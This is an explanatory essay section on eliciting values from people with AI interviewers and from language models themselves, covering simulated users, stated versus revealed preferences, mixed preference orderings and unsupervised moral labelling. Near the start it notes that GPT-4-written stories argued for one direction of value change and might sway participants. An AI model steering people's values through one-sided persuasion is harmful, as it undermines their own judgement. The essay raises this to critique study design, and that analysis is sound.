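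The study doesn't show whether the interviews changed people's values or helped them express values they already had, because nobody measured their views beforehand. Participants' feeling of being well represented doesn't show this either. In an experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues on correcting a model's inferences, people preferred profiles that predicted their film choices no better than the alternatives. Someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" and ends with a card about wise mentors may have discovered what lay behind the slogan. They may equally have lost the part of their view that mattered most, since the definition of a value excludes the belief that an act is simply forbidden. However, people whose first messages were more ideological felt just as well represented as the others.

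The stories in the second stage are closer to persuasion than the interviews are. GPT-4 wrote each one to make a change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read a case for one direction only. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. They could find out by showing half the participants a story with the change reversed. If most people in each group approved of the change they read about, the links would reflect GPT-4's writing more than the participants' moral judgement.

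A system that serves only one person, such as Carmen, could ask her to judge a few cases before the interview and again some days later, when passing effects have had time to fade. Where her verdicts differ, it could show her both and let her decide which to use. The early verdicts would not be perfectly neutral, because judging a case is itself a form of questioning, and she might stick to her first answers just to be consistent.

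## What happens when the one questioned is a language model?

Researchers question language models about values for two purposes. Some use a model as a simulated user, which answers as a described person would, to test an elicitation method without paying participants. The simulated user is only useful if it behaves like the person it replaces. Other researchers want to know which values the model itself expresses. They have no such person to compare it with, so they check whether its answers to one kind of question agree with its choices in another.

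### GATE with simulated users

Li and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human participants, because simulated users would let researchers test new methods faster. They gave GPT-4 a short description of each user. For articles, this was a biographical sketch, such as one of a junior surgeon at a regional hospital who runs marathons and learns languages. For email addresses, it was a regular expression, a formula that defines exactly which strings to accept. For the bread cases, it was a statement of the user's moral theory, such as "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics". Other personas were utilitarians and ethical egoists.

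Each session lasted five questions instead of five minutes. Li and colleagues rescored the human transcripts by number of questions, then checked whether the methods that did better with simulated users also did better with people. They generally did for articles and email addresses, but not for the bread cases. Li and colleagues suggest that a one-line description may not capture the subtleties of human moral reasoning, and that even their largest models may be unable to simulate it.

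This comparison used very little data, ranking at most six methods for articles and four in each of the other domains. In the moral domain, the human ranking was also uncertain because questions and prompts had shown no clear difference. The order was partly due to chance, so even a perfect simulation might not have reproduced it. The moral result is a good reason not to rely on these personas, but it doesn't prove that simulation fails for moral judgements in general.

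### Why a one-line persona may be too consistent

A simulated Kantian's answers and test verdicts both come from the same line of text. GPT-4 played the user and made the predictions, so once the transcript revealed the theory, the predictor had as much information about it as the user did. Li and colleagues also ran GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word every time, so the same question would nearly always get the same answer.

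Real people are less predictable than a perfectly consistent persona. Five questions would be plenty to identify the persona's bread rule, but barely enough if Carmen were a real person whose answers varied as much as people's did on the divisive kidney comparisons.

A persona also lacks some of the problems that questions are meant to solve. People can forget to mention something, but a persona's description is always in its prompt. Li and colleagues told the persona to answer "in the shortest way with minimal additional explanation", which removes the reasons that make open answers informative. The real participant who objected to breaking into a closed store explained why, but a persona given that instruction might have answered only "no".

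But a persona can also make open-ended questions look better than they are. A simulated Kantian can reveal nearly all of its values by naming its theory when asked what principle it follows. Few people have a name for their view, and those who do may not apply it strictly. It is therefore hard to say which methods gain an advantage from being tested on one-line personas.

### Tests against real people

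Several researchers have compared simulated users with real ones since 2025. In the largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style, and showed no realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users.

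These tasks measured whether an agent could get something done, not whether it learned what someone values. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), which is closer to GATE, tested several algorithms for inferring a person's writing preferences, once with GPT-4o as the user and once with people. The results differed greatly, and biases in the simulation distorted the algorithms' scores. The human participants also caused difficulties that a method has to handle in real use, such as settling for a text that was good enough.

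Simulated people can also differ from each other too little or too much. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), changing a persona's age, gender or student status made little difference to its answers. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) compares human and model answers in an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. Human preferences varied little from group to group, but GPT-4's changed considerably when it was assigned a political persona. A method has nothing personal to learn if a weak cue leaves all the simulated users alike, and learning is too easy if a strong label turns each of them into a stereotype. "Kantian" seems more like a political label than an age, though nobody has tested this for the bread personas.

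Language models can also miss small changes in wording that matter to people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that models closely match people's average moral ratings on 30 scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same. Newer models may no longer make this particular mistake. But the bread cases depend on similar details, such as whether the shop is large or the baker is poor, and if a simulated user misses those details, it can't show which method would have found them.

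Some of the evidence is more positive. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulations, describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of 70 preregistered survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the actual average effects at about 0.85 to 0.94. This is some reason for optimism, because ranking elicitation methods also requires predicting average differences between groups. However, a model can separate large effects from small ones across 70 varied experiments and still put four similar methods in the wrong order.

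### Better simulated users

Giving a simulator examples of a particular person's judgements seems to help only a little. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested how well models could predict a particular evaluator's judgements of chatbot answers. Random guessing scored 0.333. Adding the evaluator's past judgements and other personal information raised a general model's score from 0.452 to 0.480 for harmlessness, and from 0.496 to 0.510 for helpfulness. These are averages over 64 combinations of model and prompt, including poor ones, so the best combinations would do better. Park and colleagues got larger gains from two-hour interviews, but they were predicting survey answers.

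*PRISM-X* (2026) uses a design that would suit GATE. Each simulated user is the twin of a real participant, with the same demographics and the participant's own description of their values. In one version, the twin ranks the conversations that the person had with four models. In the other, it talks to the four models itself and then ranks them. For GATE, a twin could first judge the 28 bread cases and then answer GPT-4's questions. Comparing both with the real person's responses would show whether the simulation gets the verdicts or the answers wrong.

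An easier improvement would be to add mistakes on purpose. Keswani and colleagues built errors into their simulated people, and someone using personas could likewise reverse one answer in ten, mainly in close cases. This would make the personas less consistent, but not forgetful, and it would not give them views that nobody wrote into the description.

Some of the newer elicitation methods, such as PEBOL, which looks for a film someone will like, have not been tested on people. For such a task, the GATE results for articles give some reason to believe that a simulation will rank methods correctly. Simulated results are harder to trust for TO-GATE because its developers also trained the model on simulated conversations. The model may have learned to ask questions that work on users who never get tired or contradict themselves. Even a small human study can change the conclusion, as it did for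 CLIPR, whose lead over GATE was less clear with people than with simulated users.

### Direct questions and concrete scenarios

The obvious way to find out what a model itself values is to give it a questionnaire. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) gave questions from the World Values Survey to three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and told them to answer as a person from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. Llama refused 10% of the questions when the prompt only named the country and 30% when the prompt described the person in detail. 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10.

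Dang and colleagues then turned the survey questions into dilemmas with two options. Instead of asking how important religion is, they described a company that is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and asked whether the model supports the change. They did not use the text the model would have written. They took the scores it gave to the letters A and B as its next word, and converted them into a probability:

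P = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

z₁ is the score for the more secular or self-expressive option, and z₂ is the score for the other. If the scores are 2 and 1, P is 0.73. The order of the options was random, so a tendency to pick option A would not look like a value.

The dilemmas separated the models better than direct questions did, and moved all three towards secular and self-expressive values. But Dang and colleagues changed three things at once, so their results don't show which change mattered: the questions became concrete, the middle of the scale disappeared, and probabilities replaced written answers. The models also could no longer refuse, since only the scores for A and B counted. Clearer differences between models are useful, but they don't prove the new answers are closer to how the models would behave.

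As a check, 65 Vietnamese participants each answered ten survey questions and 30 dilemmas, three for each survey question. Their survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the dilemmas on six of the ten topics. The correlation was strong for the importance of God (0.65) and respect for authority (0.58). It was negative for trust in other people (−0.30), so those dilemmas may have measured something else. Happiness showed no significant relation. Participants reported how happy they were in the survey, but in the dilemmas they chose whether to put happiness before duty.

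### Letting a model decline to choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how far the two agree in 24 language models. For stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflict. This produced two rankings of the values for each model, which they compared by rank correlation.

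In some runs, the model had to choose. In others, it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking.

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | Must choose | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

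The first change helps because a model without a firm view must still pick a value when it has only two options, and its answer may depend on something trivial, such as the wording. Allowing it to decline removes these answers. The models declined to choose in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. In the last row, many models also declined most of the dilemmas, leaving too few choices for a reliable ranking. The near-zero correlations are therefore more often due to the models giving no clear order, and aren't evidence that these models act against their stated values.

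Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its prompt before the dilemmas, much as a user might list their own values. This slightly improved agreement for a few models but often worsened it, including for all the Claude models. Their paper cites earlier work in which similar instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. Poole and Jahanbakhsh similarly found that, with human profiles, naming the two values that mattered in a dilemma worked better than describing all 19.

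### More than one ordering in the same model

Ranking a model's values assumes that the model has one order of preference. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open models. They asked about every pair among 50 items many times, with different wordings and in both orders. One task asked which of two people from the Moral Machine should be sacrificed. GPT-OSS 20B chose the male athlete over the male executive and the executive over the old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

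A mixture of orderings can produce such a circle, even though no single ordering can. Suppose a model uses each of these three orderings a third of the time.

| Ordering | Sacrificed first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Athlete | Executive | Old woman |
| 2 | Executive | Old woman | Athlete |
| 3 | Old woman | Athlete | Executive |

The model will choose the athlete over the executive, the executive over the old woman, and the old woman over the athlete, each two thirds of the time. Each ordering is consistent, but combining them produces a cycle. Political theorists have long known this problem from voting.

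Random errors around one ordering can also produce an occasional circle. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested whether the circles were larger than independent errors could explain, and in nearly every case they were. They then extended the Bradley-Terry model, which OPEN uses for news articles, to several orderings:

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ]

The sum runs over the orderings k. πₖ is the share of ordering k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ordering, and αₖ is the probability that the model's choice is random, like a coin toss. Suppose there are no random choices and only two orderings. The first has a 60% share and picks the athlete with probability 0.9, and the second has a 40% share and picks the athlete with probability 0.2. The overall probability of picking the athlete is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. That looks like a weak preference, although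 the first ordering strongly favors the athlete and the second strongly favors the alternative.

In most cases, the extended model predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, and some of the largest gains were on the Moral Machine. The number of orderings needed varied widely. On the Moral Machine, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one.

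An ordering can reflect confusion rather than values. Some models also needed several orderings to compare the populations of American cities, where there is a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet confirmed the orderings by other means, such as examining the models' reasoning, and that related errors across items could produce similar patterns.

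### Moral labels without human answers

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which has a model label a whole set of moral claims as true or false instead of asking for its opinions one at a time. The search uses no human answers. It starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes adding or changing one. It usually keeps the change if the labels become easier for the model to predict from one another and do not contradict each other.

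The labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models tested on a sample of 2,024 everyday moral judgements. On a second collection, the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% for common-sense morality, but only from 49% to 60% for utilitarian comparisons. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of weighing consequences.

The human labels in that second collection cover cases on which people largely agreed, because its creators had discarded ambiguous ones. A high score therefore shows that the model can reproduce a consensus, but it doesn't show where Carmen departs from it. Coherence would not show this either, since Anna's rule against all theft and Carmen's rule about need and harm are both coherent. The search would presumably favour whichever pattern of verdicts the model learned better from its training text. Alizadeh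 and colleagues note that the method works when a concept is already prominent in the model, and that people still need to check the results.

### What carries over to people

The answer options matter for people too. Participants in the GATE experiment had to say "yes" or "no" to all 28 bread cases, so someone with no settled view looked the same as someone with a firm one. If they could also answer "It depends", the researchers could score the firm verdicts separately and see whether questions predict those better than prompts do. But the models often declined to give a verdict, and if people did the same, there would be little left to score. Asking people for a verdict and then how sure they are would avoid that problem.

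Abstract and concrete questions can also give different results for the same person, as the Vietnamese survey shows. This is another reason to check a written prompt against a few concrete cases.

Other techniques work only on models. Researchers can read a model's probabilities directly and ask it the same question a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts. A person remembers, gets bored and may change their mind because of the question. A model may also refuse to answer because its developers trained it to, while a person may refuse because they find the question too private or are unsure of the answer.

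The finding about several orderings may carry over, but the existing human data can't show this. Chawla and colleagues found three orderings in human answers to the Moral Machine, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common protects children and pregnant women, and the second protects doctors and executives. Those answers came from many different people, so each person may have had only one ordering. The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues collected hundreds of answers from each participant over two weeks. Fitting the same kind of mixture model to one person's answers could show whether that person switches between a few stable outlooks or makes mistakes.
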